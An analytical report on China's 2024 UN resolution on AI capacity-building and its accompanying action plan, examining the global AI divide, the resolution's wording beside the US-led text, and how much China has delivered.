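# China's AI capacity-building agenda: the 2024 UN resolution and action plan

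## The AI divide and China's argument about it

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-proposed resolution on international cooperation in building AI capacity without a vote. On 25 September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a programme offered by China alone, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Both are based on the claim that the world cannot govern AI well while most countries lack the means to build, use or judge it, and that the UN is the place to fix this.

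The AI divide is diplomats' term for the gap, between countries and within them, in the ability to design, build, use and benefit from AI. The proposed remedy is capacity-building, meaning help that leaves a country able to do something for itself. For AI, that covers computing power, data, skills, models and the rules to go with them. Most of the countries that lag behind belong to the Global South, a political rather than geographic term for developing countries. China counts itself part of the Global South, although it ranks second in the world in both computing power and models.

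Resolution 78/311 is a recommendation. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind members on a few internal matters, such as the UN's budget, and very little else. A state that ignores the resolution breaks no law, and no state owes money under it. Its value is political, because diplomats and UN agencies can cite it as the agreed view of all members.

### How wide the gap is

The newest worldwide figures on computing power and models are in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025. In that year, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the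 rest of the world 13. The rest of the world includes rich countries such as Germany and Japan as well as poor ones such as Chad, so the divide in building AI is between two countries and everyone else, which is not quite the North-South divide that the diplomacy suggests.

An earlier count fits that picture better. The UN AI Advisory Body reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. The count presumably doesn't include China among developing countries, although China considers itself one.

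Use of AI is less lopsided. Microsoft, in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), estimated that 17.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year. The share was 27.5 per cent in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), reported Microsoft's second-quarter figures as 28.8 and 16.2 per cent. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but in both quarters a working-age person in the North was about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as one in the South. Microsoft extrapolates these estimates from its own products' usage data and adjusts for internet access and the mix of devices in each country.

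National rankings also show a gap between AI use and capacity. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of AI use in the first quarter, at 70.1 per cent. The United States, with three quarters of the large-cluster computing power, came 21st with 31.3 per cent. A country can therefore use a great deal of AI that it did not build. The Scientific Panel's members worry that countries that depend on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access to AI while losing practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems suit local needs.

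Many people have no internet access at all. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that one-third of humanity was still offline (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). *2bn still offline as AI era takes off* (Bika, 2026) gave a lower figure in November, with about 2 billion people offline, or roughly a quarter, and 6.3 billion online.

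Skills are harder to measure, and the evidence is patchy. The United Nations panel reported that around a third of teachers used AI as of 2024 and about 40 per cent had some training in it. Teachers who did not use it most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. The panel also found that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

The count of national AI strategies is firmer. In July 2025, Guterres reported to the General Assembly that 59 per cent of member states had no such strategy in 2024 (*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, 2025, UN document A/79/966). Among the least developed countries, the UN's formal category for the poorest, the figure was 84 per cent. This is the weakest of the indicators, since a ministry can write a strategy without owning any processors, and Guterres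 noted that many countries with strategies had no clear plan for carrying them out.

### Five tiers and a floor

In the same document, Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity based on their computing supply, access to data, skilled workers, international collaboration, the size of their digital economy and whether they have a strategy.

| Tier | Where a country stands | What would move it up |
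|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and connectivity, scarce data, very few experts, usually no strategy | A minimum capacity, a phased national plan and a national AI centre |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or ministries; pilots in health, education or farming | More computing, a choice of priority sectors, uses that prove their worth |
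| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-scale computing such as a national data centre; start-ups emerging; a strategy in operation | Larger infrastructure, money for start-ups, laws that deal with privacy and discrimination |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use by government and business; national computing platforms and advanced cloud access | The hardware, skills and research to train large models |
| 4, "AI developers" | Foundation models and leading research of its own | Already at the frontier |

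The step from tier 0 to tier 1 matters most for the argument about governance. It requires what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible capacity" in computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. Reusing models reduces costs. A health ministry, for example, can adapt an existing model to a local language instead of training one from scratch, and can rent computing from a cloud provider for much of its work. Guterres put the initial cost of moving a first cohort of countries up a tier at $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years.

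So the UN is aiming for a minimum level of capacity, well short of parity. The UN AI Advisory Body called it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that the richest countries and companies struggle to get. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* similarly argues that developing countries can benefit without building giant general-purpose models, but that importing tools will not be enough, because somebody has to fit them to local languages, data and institutions. All of this depends on electricity, and the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak power supply first among constraints that also include connectivity, skills and management.

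### Who writes the rules

The other half of the problem is representation. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body took seven prominent efforts to govern AI from outside the UN and checked which countries were party to each. The sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies
- the AI principles of the G20
- the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
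- a G7 ministers' statement
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. The G7 members were the only countries party to all seven.

The 118 absent countries were 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the UN's group of Western states. The count leaves out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, so it overstates how absent these countries have been. It also dates from 2024. The Scientific Panel repeated the figure in July 2026 and credited it to the UN's trade and development agency, but this is probably still the 2024 count.

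### From Xi's initiative to Shanghai

China was making its case before any of these UN counts appeared. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the text 20 October in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The ministry's previous position paper on AI, from November 2022, was about ethics. The initiative kept that theme and added that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It therefore called for a greater voice for developing countries, help for them in closing the gap, and talks within the UN framework about an international body to govern AI. It also objected to exclusive blocs and to technological barriers that hold other countries back.

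The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a non-binding statement, came out of China's annual World AI Conference on 4 July 2024, three days after the General Assembly adopted the resolution. It went further than the initiative, which had supported discussions within the UN, by backing the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Like the initiative, it called for a larger voice for developing countries.

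A later study by China's Zhejiang Lab, publicised by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference (2026), calls the problem the "global intelligence divide" and blames it on a small number of countries and technology corporations that dominate computing, models and talent. The Scientific Panel's figures place China among those countries.

### The argument, step by step

None of China's texts sets the reasoning out as a proof. Put in order, it runs like this:

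1. Every state has an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. Most states cannot exercise that right, because they lack computing power, data, skills and institutions.
3. A state without capacity can neither benefit from AI nor help to make the rules for it.
4. Rules made without those states are therefore unfair and incomplete.
5. So capacity-building belongs inside the governance of AI, and the UN should lead it.

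Step 1 is normative, and steps 2 and 3 are factual. Step 4 is both, because "unfair" is a moral judgement and "incomplete" is a factual claim. Step 5 is a recommendation that rests on an unstated factual assumption that the UN would do the job better than the alternatives.

The evidence for step 2 is good, but step 1 is ambiguous. A right to develop AI could mean only that nobody may obstruct a country's efforts, which would count against export controls on chips but oblige no one to give anything. Or it could mean that others must help, which is a far bigger demand and the one that capacity-building needs. China's initiative includes both ideas without distinguishing them.

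Step 3 is only partly right. Whether a country took part in the seven initiatives depended largely on which international groups it already belonged to. San Marino trains no leading models, but by the Advisory Body's count it belongs to at least one of the initiatives, as every Western state does, presumably because it is a member of the Council of Europe. China has the world's second-largest stock of computing power but is not among the seven countries that belong to all of them.

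This leaves the last step open to the objection that aid and rule-making are separate tasks, which separate bodies can do. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres offered as a model for AI, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. It does not license medicines, and nobody thinks drug regulators should have waited for it. Rules also don't always require every state to take part. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles by treaty without first helping other countries build them. If two countries produce nearly nine in ten of the notable models, an agreement between them might do more for safety than one signed by 193 states.

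A defender of China's argument can answer that AI rules, unlike a missile treaty, have to work far from the laboratories where the technology is developed. The Scientific Panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and its members gave the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa conducted in local languages through mobile money. Regulators in California or Brussels are unlikely to be the first to spot such a scam. Somebody in Nairobi needs the staff and equipment to test the system and report what it does. This is good evidence for the word "incomplete" in step 4.

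The United Nations Secretary-General also made this connection, listing meaningful participation in talks on AI rules and standards among the benefits of the minimum capacity. In his scheme, a country can already take part in this way at tier 1. A delegate without technical advice at home can vote but has little to contribute to the discussion. Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, gave the recipients' perspective. Karim reported that she called the region's early successes with AI "wins within a system the Pacific did not design". She added that the rules are still being written, so the Pacific should help to shape them now.

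I find no gap in that reply as far as it goes, but it does not reach the UN.

The reply ties capacity to rule-making, but a regional bank or a coalition of donors could supply the capacity just as well. The case for the UN therefore has to rest on membership, because it is the one body where the 118 absentees already have seats. The Advisory Body's design reflects this, with a policy dialogue on governance and, separately, a network and a fund for capacity, all within one UN framework. This supports a forum open to every state, with funding so that poor countries can use it, but it is a much weaker case for giving the UN the lead on technical standards or on whatever the United States and China need to settle between themselves about their most powerful systems.

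## The July 2024 resolution and what the UN did with it

China put its argument to the General Assembly in a five-page draft resolution dated 25 June 2024, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The draft had 28 sponsors, of which 14 were African, ten Asian and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. They included no Western state, and India, Brazil and South Africa were also absent. When the Assembly adopted the resolution six days later, it had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. Wang Yi later put the number at 143. Sponsorship doesn't commit a government to spend money or take action, so the increase mainly shows that few governments saw a threat in the wording.

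The text the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July matches the draft, so the bargaining over the wording must have come earlier. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), mentions four rounds of consultations with member states, plus bilateral talks. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said his government had accepted the "reasonable views and suggestions" of other members, but Xinhua did not list any of the changes.

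Washington stressed its own influence. Nate Evans, spokesman for the US mission to the UN, said the Chinese text fitted the vision the United States had set out in March, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*. He was referring to resolution 78/265, the US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to win China's support for that resolution, and China did become a co-sponsor. American support for the Chinese resolution in July seems partly to have been a way of returning the favour.

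The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote, along with three others that created World Fair Play Day, World Kiswahili Language Day and World Conjoined Twins Day. It spent most of its time that day on the prevention of atrocities, which gave the United Nations press summary its title, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide, Speakers in General Assembly Call for*. The only speech on AI in the summary is the one in which China's representative introduced the text. Xinhua wrote of "over 140 countries saying yes", but that is the number of sponsors.

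### What the Assembly asked for, and of whom

A UN resolution opens with a preamble of reasons and then sets out its requests in numbered operative paragraphs. This one has 15.

| Who is addressed | Paragraphs | What the Assembly wants | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assembly's own members, as a body | 1 | To bridge the AI divide and step up cooperation | No sum, no date |
| Member states | 2, 4, 5, 7, 11 | AI in national plans; wider access to infrastructure and skills; training, shared knowledge and technology; protection for languages; action against bias | "where appropriate"; "on mutually agreed terms"; donors "in a position to do so" |
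| The "international community" | 2, 3, 6 | More finance and technical help; good conditions for cooperation and business | Nobody in particular has to act |
| Governments, companies, civil society and universities | 8 | Fewer barriers for women, disabled people, the poor, rural areas and others | "as appropriate" |
| UN agencies | 9, 13 | Research, progress reports, tailored help, practical cooperation | "within their respective mandates and resources"; "voluntary" frameworks |
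| Development banks and other international bodies | 10 | Stronger AI capacity in developing countries | The same limit of mandates and resources |
| The UN as a whole | 12, 14 | Support for its coordinating role; interest in its other AI talks | No task |
| The Secretary-General | 15 | A report on developing countries' difficulties, with recommendations | "within existing resources, processes and documents" |

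Diplomats choose a resolution's verbs by strength. The Assembly "encourages" in five paragraphs and "calls upon" in six, which is firmer but still leaves the decision to whoever is addressed. It "requests" something only once, in paragraph 15, from the Secretary-General. Because the Secretary-General works for the member states, that comes close to an order. It is also the only task with a deadline.

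The resolution's qualifiers also limit what it requires. Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" means the owner must consent and can set a price, so a company that refuses to license its model to a Kenyan university does not violate the resolution. "Within existing resources" means no new money for the UN's staff. The further words "processes and documents" let the Secretary-General respond in a report he was already writing.

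Although the divide is widest in computing power, the words "compute" and "chips" do not appear in the resolution. The closest term is "infrastructure" in paragraph 4, in a passage about connecting people to digital networks. Paragraph 5 mentions joint research laboratories, but the Assembly made them voluntary.

China also got only part of what it wanted on the last step of its argument, that the UN should lead. Fu told reporters that China wished to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, according to Lederer's (2024) Associated Press report, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. But in paragraph 12, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which is aid. On governance, the preamble backs a larger part for developing countries in international "processes and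 forums", without putting the UN above the others.

Human rights are more prominent in the resolution than a reader might expect from a Chinese-sponsored text. The preamble recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, paragraph 2 ties national AI plans to "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", and in paragraph 3 the Assembly emphasises that states must respect fundamental freedoms. But the resolution does not name any use of AI that would violate these rights or freedoms.

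The preamble limits the resolution to the "non-military domain", as the US-led resolution does. Fu said that military AI mattered too, and that China broadly supported an idea, then under discussion among some states, for a separate Assembly resolution on it. Leaving military AI out of this one made consensus easier, since neither Washington nor Beijing had to discuss its armed forces in a text about development.

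### Paragraph 6 and the American investment rule

In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On 21 June, four days before the date of the draft, the US Treasury announced a proposed rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the negotiations, then told reporters that China firmly opposed "these sanctions". He said they would split the world's AI standards and rules, and that he did not think American actions fostered an inclusive business environment.

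Washington could sponsor the words without legal risk, because the paragraph binds nobody and mentions no particular measure. American officials also had a reading of it that left their rule untouched. The Assembly was dealing with civilian AI, and in paragraph 6 only with "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, while the Treasury defended its rule as a way to keep American money and know-how from strengthening China's military. But the same chips and models often serve both purposes, so a rule aimed at the military also hits civilian companies, which weakens that defence.

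The paragraph can also be used against Beijing. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid services from producing content "inciting subversion of state power", among many other things. An American chatbot company could reasonably question how "open" a market with such rules is.

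China had proposed blunter language in talks on another UN digital text, apparently the Global Digital Compact. Devex reported that it wanted states to "refrain from abusing unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' digital economies. It also wanted economic development recognised as the "primary and basic human right". Neither phrase is in the resolution. The closest wording is a concern in the preamble that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI's development. China can apply that to US sanctions, though the United States can reply that its sanctions are lawful.

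Washington probably signed because refusing would have hurt it more than Fu's press conference did. It had just spent months asking developing countries to back its own AI resolution, and holding out over one vague paragraph in a text meant to help them would have given China a far better story to tell.

### Beside the US-led resolution

The two resolutions share more than Fu's fair but incomplete description suggests. Fu called them complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity. The operative part of the US-led text, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies as *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), opens with a resolve "to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". China's paragraph 1 starts the same way. Both texts include technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, concern for languages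 in the data used to train large language models, and support for developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in talks on AI governance.

An American-led text in March thus already included two of the steps in China's argument, that most countries lack capacity and that they need a bigger say. Developing countries were partly responsible for this. US diplomats told Axios that they had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries, and that developing countries had asked for language on threats to jobs and on basic infrastructure such as electricity and broadband.

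The differences are mostly in what each side chose to spell out:

| Subject | US-led resolution (March) | China's resolution (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights; no such demand to stop |
| Privacy | Part of the definition of trustworthy AI, and of several requests | No mention |
| Safeguards | Testing before release, incident reports, content labels, human oversight | General wish for safe and reliable systems; action against bias |
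| Data | "Trusted cross-border data flows" | Benefits and risks of open data |
| Computing power | Help for developing countries to "harness data and compute resources" | No mention |
| Business | Conditions that favour innovation and investment | A "non-discriminatory" environment, and fair competition |
| Development aid | Funding, technology, connectivity and skills | The same, plus joint laboratories, training centres and South-South cooperation |

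The privacy row shows the most telling difference. Both texts define trustworthy AI in almost the same words, as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, but the American list also includes "privacy preserving". Someone worked from the earlier American definition and either cut that phrase or declined to restore it. Much of the remaining difference has a more innocent explanation, because a resolution about capacity has less need to list safeguards, and China's text reaffirms the US-led resolution in its preamble.

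On development, China added detail and institutions more than it raised ambitions. The US-led text had already urged states to mobilise financing and technical assistance for developing countries "urgently". China's clearer contribution was to devote a whole resolution to capacity-building, which a diplomat from Zambia or Laos can cite without picking the relevant passages out of 17 lettered clauses on safeguards and other matters.

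### The reception

Press accounts in July 2024 mostly treated the resolution as a matter between the United States and China. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called it "largely symbolic" and said it mattered mainly as part of the contest to write the rules for AI. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, in the *South China Morning Post*, described it as a diplomatic win for Beijing. Lederer put more weight on cooperation, writing that the two resolutions showed that the rivals both wanted to shape the technology but had worked together on the first international steps.

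Xinhua, by contrast, hailed a "historic consensus" that "fully embodies" the core principles of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The resolution's text does not support this claim, because it mentions neither the exclusive blocs that Xi had objected to nor a new international body, and paragraph 6 contains only a mild version of his complaint about technological barriers.

The South Centre, a Geneva think tank whose members are developing countries, gave the fullest reading from the developing world. Its executive director, Correa (2024), welcomed the resolution in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* and singled out paragraph 6 and the preamble's words on open-source software and open models. He thought open models could be essential for developing countries, which fits the UN's later view that adapting an existing model is the cheap way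 to start. He also warned that conflicting national interests and a shortage of resources would make the resolution hard to carry out.

Correa, though, credited the Assembly with two calls that the resolution does not contain, one for robust frameworks against cyberattacks and the other for international agreements on AI governance. The Assembly noted the "potential risks" of open models in the same sentence as their benefits.

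Bloomberg's description of the resolution as "symbolic" is accurate in that it provided no money and imposed no obligations. The American Society of International Law note had made a similar point about the US-led resolution, which set goals and principles but no rules or governing body, so this weakness was not unique to China's resolution. Whether China's resolution was more than symbolic depends on what governments and the UN did afterwards.

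### What followed, and what caused it

The UN has done a good deal of work on AI capacity since July 2024, but most of it did not come from China's resolution. The main source is the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders adopted in New York in September 2024. Correa cites a draft of the Compact dated 26 June, five days before the Assembly adopted the resolution, and notes that the drafts at the time already had several paragraphs on AI. Governments were working on both texts at once, so ideas may well have passed between them, but the Compact did not come from the resolution. In paragraph 14 of the resolution, the Assembly only "looks forward" to the Compact's discussions on capacity and to the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body.

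The Compact led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly set up in a single resolution. Iraq spoke at the adoption on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. The dialogue is a forum for policy discussion and consensus-building, and the United Nations says its aims include closing digital divides. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue gives capacity-building a regular place in the UN's talks on governance, much as China had argued for, but it does not supply processors, money or training, which have to come through other channels.

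In the Compact, governments also asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building. Guterres responded with A/79/966, the document with the five tiers of AI maturity. A $3 billion target for a Global Fund on AI followed, matching the top of his estimate for a first group of countries. That is less than a twentieth of what the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, his model for the fund, has disbursed. The target is small relative to the problem, and meeting it still depends entirely on donors.

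The capacity-building network has moved further. The UN AI Advisory Body recommended it in 2024 as a way for national and regional centres to share expertise, computing power and data. By July 2026 more than 20 countries had nominated centres. Nominating a centre takes little effort, and is weak evidence that the centre has equipment to share rather than needing some itself. The resolution also sought capacity-building centres and help from the UN system, but the network comes more directly from the Advisory Body's proposal.

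In paragraph 15, the Assembly requested a report for its 80th session, which ran from September 2025 to September 2026. This report is the only UN work that the resolution alone ordered. A/79/966 covers some of the same topics, but it should not count as a result of the resolution because Guterres wrote it about financing, for the 79th session, in response to a request in the Compact.

The resolution's influence is easier to trace outside the UN's own staff and budget. Twelve weeks after its adoption, Wang Yi presented the action plan as China's way of carrying it out, and China and Zambia later formed the Group of Friends to keep member states discussing AI capacity-building.

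## The September 2024 action plan and what China has delivered

Wang Yi announced the action plan in New York on 25 September 2024, at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted during the General Assembly's annual debate. More than 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, the China Media Project's record of Chinese AI diplomacy. The speakers' list included Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, and the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed.

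In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) described China as "both an advocate and a doer" and cited a first training workshop in Shanghai, attended that month by people from nearly 40 countries. Wang also said that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony" and that countries that judge solely by their own values will only create division. Both remarks were presumably aimed at the United States, though Wang did not name it.

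### Five goals and ten actions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the plan two days later, and a blog post, *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025), reproduces the English text in full. It opens with five goals for the world as a whole:

- infrastructure: AI and digital systems that work together across borders, so that the Global South can "truly access AI"
- industry: AI in manufacturing, farming, the green transition and conservation, under the label "AI Plus", which is also the name of China's domestic programme
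- skills: training for professionals, AI in schools and basic knowledge for the public
- data: lawful flows across borders, less biased data sets and possibly a global platform for sharing data
- safety: joint assessment of risks, with common standards

Ten actions that China itself offers to take come next.

| | China's offer | Wording | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint AI infrastructure and laboratories | "ready to" | Whether any exist |
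| 2 | Joint work on models and their use in health, farming, education, industry and poverty reduction | "ready to" | Very little, since one project would do |
| 3 | AI for climate, green development and biodiversity | "ready to" | Very little, for the same reason |
| 4 | A platform for cooperation, and open-source communities with Chinese companies | "ready to" | Whether the platform exists |
| 5 | Short and medium-term training, and shared teaching materials | "will" | Whether courses run, but not whether there are enough |
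| 6 | Ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | "will" | A number and a date |
| 7 | AI literacy among the public | "ready to" | Very little, with no starting figure or target |
| 8 | Language and data resources | "ready to" | Whether any data sets exist |
| 9 | Data infrastructure and fair use of global data | "ready to" | Very little |
| 10 | Shared policies on testing, certification and regulation | "ready to" | Whether officials met |

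Eight of the ten entries begin "China is ready to". China can meet that wording even if no partner comes forward, so a lack of results would not show that it broke its word. Only the workshops have a number and a deadline. No action has a budget, and China did not specify whether a partner would receive a grant, a loan or a sales offer.

The General Assembly's resolution had asked everyone in general to help. The plan mainly adds a named provider, China, which lists what it might do. China also used the plan to reassert a broader role for the UN. It repeats the resolution's wording on a central UN role in development cooperation, but under the safety goal China also supports risk frameworks, standards and a "governance system under the framework of the U.N." The data goals include privacy, which the resolution omits.

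The phrase "human rights", prominent in the resolution, does not appear in the plan, where the only rights mentioned are the digital and AI rights of women and children. The plan also omits disabled people, the poor and rural areas, all of which the Assembly had singled out.

China could reply that the plan's first paragraph promises to "fully implement" the resolution, including its language on rights, and that a list of training courses has little need for human rights provisions of its own. That is reasonable for most of the ten actions but weaker for the tenth, because a government that adopts Chinese practice on regulating AI may be borrowing from a system that forbids chatbots to produce subversive content. A reference to human rights would have given that government some standard for deciding what to leave out.

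### What a very poor country could get from it

A hypothetical country in tier 0 of the Secretary-General's scale has unreliable power, a handful of AI experts and few digital texts in its main language. Its health ministry wants a system that answers nurses' questions in that language. This example tests the ten actions against such a country's need for computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse trained models.

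For computing, the ministry would turn to action 1. Joint infrastructure could mean a small data centre, but the plan does not mention computing power or electricity, and a data centre is of little use where the power fails every afternoon. The plan may be vague on this point partly because China itself is short of advanced chips.

Help with data is a better fit. Under actions 8 and 9, Chinese and local specialists could record speech, digitise clinic manuals and build a test set of nurses' questions. The ministry would have to negotiate who owns the resulting data, since China set no terms for ownership.

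Actions 5, 6 and 7 all concern skills, and the only firm number in them is ten workshops. If each workshop took one person per country, as the second one roughly did, the ministry would get ten places, each for a few days. That might be enough training to write a sensible tender, but it would not produce the two or three engineers needed to keep the system running. To train them, the ministry would depend on the longer courses in action 5, for which China gave no number.

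Reusing a trained model is the easiest of the four needs to meet, because the ministry can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run, without asking Beijing. Actions 2 and 4 would be useful if they brought people to help adapt it. Action 10 could help the country write the national strategy it probably lacks. Action 3, on climate, meets none of the four needs directly.

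The ten actions therefore cover all four needs on paper, but China promised a specific amount only of short training, and its offer on computing, the most expensive need, is the vaguest.

### The count of ten workshops

China appears to have published no tally of the ten workshops and seminars, so outsiders have to compile their own. China and the UN held the first Workshop on AI Capacity Building in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, according to SHEITC (2024), the city's industry commission. This workshop cannot count towards the ten because it came before the plan and China promised the ten in addition to it.

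The second workshop, at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025, lasted six days and brought together 37 representatives of 35 developing countries, China Daily (2025) reported. The third opened in Shanghai that October with 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao (2026) in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report sympathetic to China's policy. China therefore held two numbered workshops between the pledge and its deadline.

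China may still have reached ten by the deadline, because "workshops and seminars" is a loose phrase and several Chinese ministries train foreigners under other titles. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) describes a two-week course that the science ministry hosted in April 2026 for 21 people from 12 developing countries. China Daily's *AI experts from 10 countries attend industrial AI training in Shanghai* (2026) reports on a 15-day course that the ministry hosted in June for experts from ten Belt and Road countries. Both courses came after the deadline, but similar ones in 2025 would presumably count.

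Chinese officials have not clarified how many workshops China has held. Asked about the third workshop in October 2025, ten weeks before the deadline, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that China had hosted such workshops "several times" (Xinhua's *China to deliver benefits of modernization to people worldwide* (2025)). Press coverage can also lead readers to count one event twice. *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) reported a capacity-building workshop at a Shanghai research institute on 23 October, with officials from Indonesia, Egypt, Zambia, Brazil and elsewhere. The date and guests suggest that this was part of the third workshop, whose programme included visits to research institutes.

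In the same speech, Wang proposed the Group of Friends, an informal group of UN members. It first met at UN headquarters on 3 December 2024, with more than 80 countries represented. By May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026).

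Fu's three workshops are probably the three numbered ones, although the first took place before the group existed. The second and third had 75 participants between them. To reach nearly 200, the first must have had more than 100, or Fu was including people who attended the meetings in New York. Fu also announced a workshop for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, to be held in Zhejiang at the end of May with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs as co-host.

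The group has kept AI capacity-building on the UN's calendar, but its practical output is harder to find. China and Zambia drew over 100 people to an event at UN headquarters in May 2025. The summary, *From Divide to Synergy* (Permanent Missions of China and Zambia to the UN, 2025), lists five recommendations, including having "more practical exchanges" and using AI "to bridge ancient wisdom with modern innovation". None specifies a project, a funding amount or a person responsible.

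It is also unclear what participants learned. China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted foreign officials at the second workshop praising China's leadership, but they were guests speaking on the first day. Nobody outside China seems to have evaluated the courses or followed up with participants.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping set a larger target, promising developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). That equals about 135 workshops the size of the one at Tsinghua, or an average of fewer than eight places a year for each of some 130 developing countries. Yao reports that the Chinese company Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young Peruvians, four times Xi's figure, though a course for young people may have little in common with a seminar for ministry staff.

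### Centres, a laboratory and a weather system

Joint laboratories, computing resources and regional centres would do more for a country's AI capacity than a week of training in Shanghai. China has announced many of them, but far fewer show signs of working.

| Partner | Project | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Laos | AI innovation cooperation centre | Released LaoAI, a Lao-language model, in September 2025; computing still in progress |
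| Brazil | Laboratory on AI and machinery for family farms | Established by a Brazilian institute and China Agricultural University; no results reported |
| Brazil | AI application cooperation centre | Memorandum signed in July 2025 |
| Africa | Digital technology cooperation centre and 20 digital projects | Agreed in September 2024, before the action plan |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | AI application cooperation centre | First proposed in May 2025; Xi promised it again in July 2026 |
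| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | AI industry innovation centre and digital academy | Announced in January 2026, with launch due that year |
| Arab League, African Union, BRICS, and the Latin American and Caribbean bloc | AI application cooperation centres | Promised by Xi in July 2026 |

Laos is the strongest evidence in China's favour. It has a centre, a model trained on Lao text, and LaoBench, a set of tests of how well models handle Lao. That is close to what the hypothetical health ministry needed. Yao does not report how many people use LaoAI or whether Lao engineers could maintain it alone, so it is unclear whether China has built capacity in Laos or only given it a tool.

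The rest of the table mostly lists signed agreements and promises. A centre with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc led by China and Russia, has appeared in three rounds of announcements, yet Xi still spoke of it as something China would develop in the future. Counting announcements would therefore overstate the number of centres.

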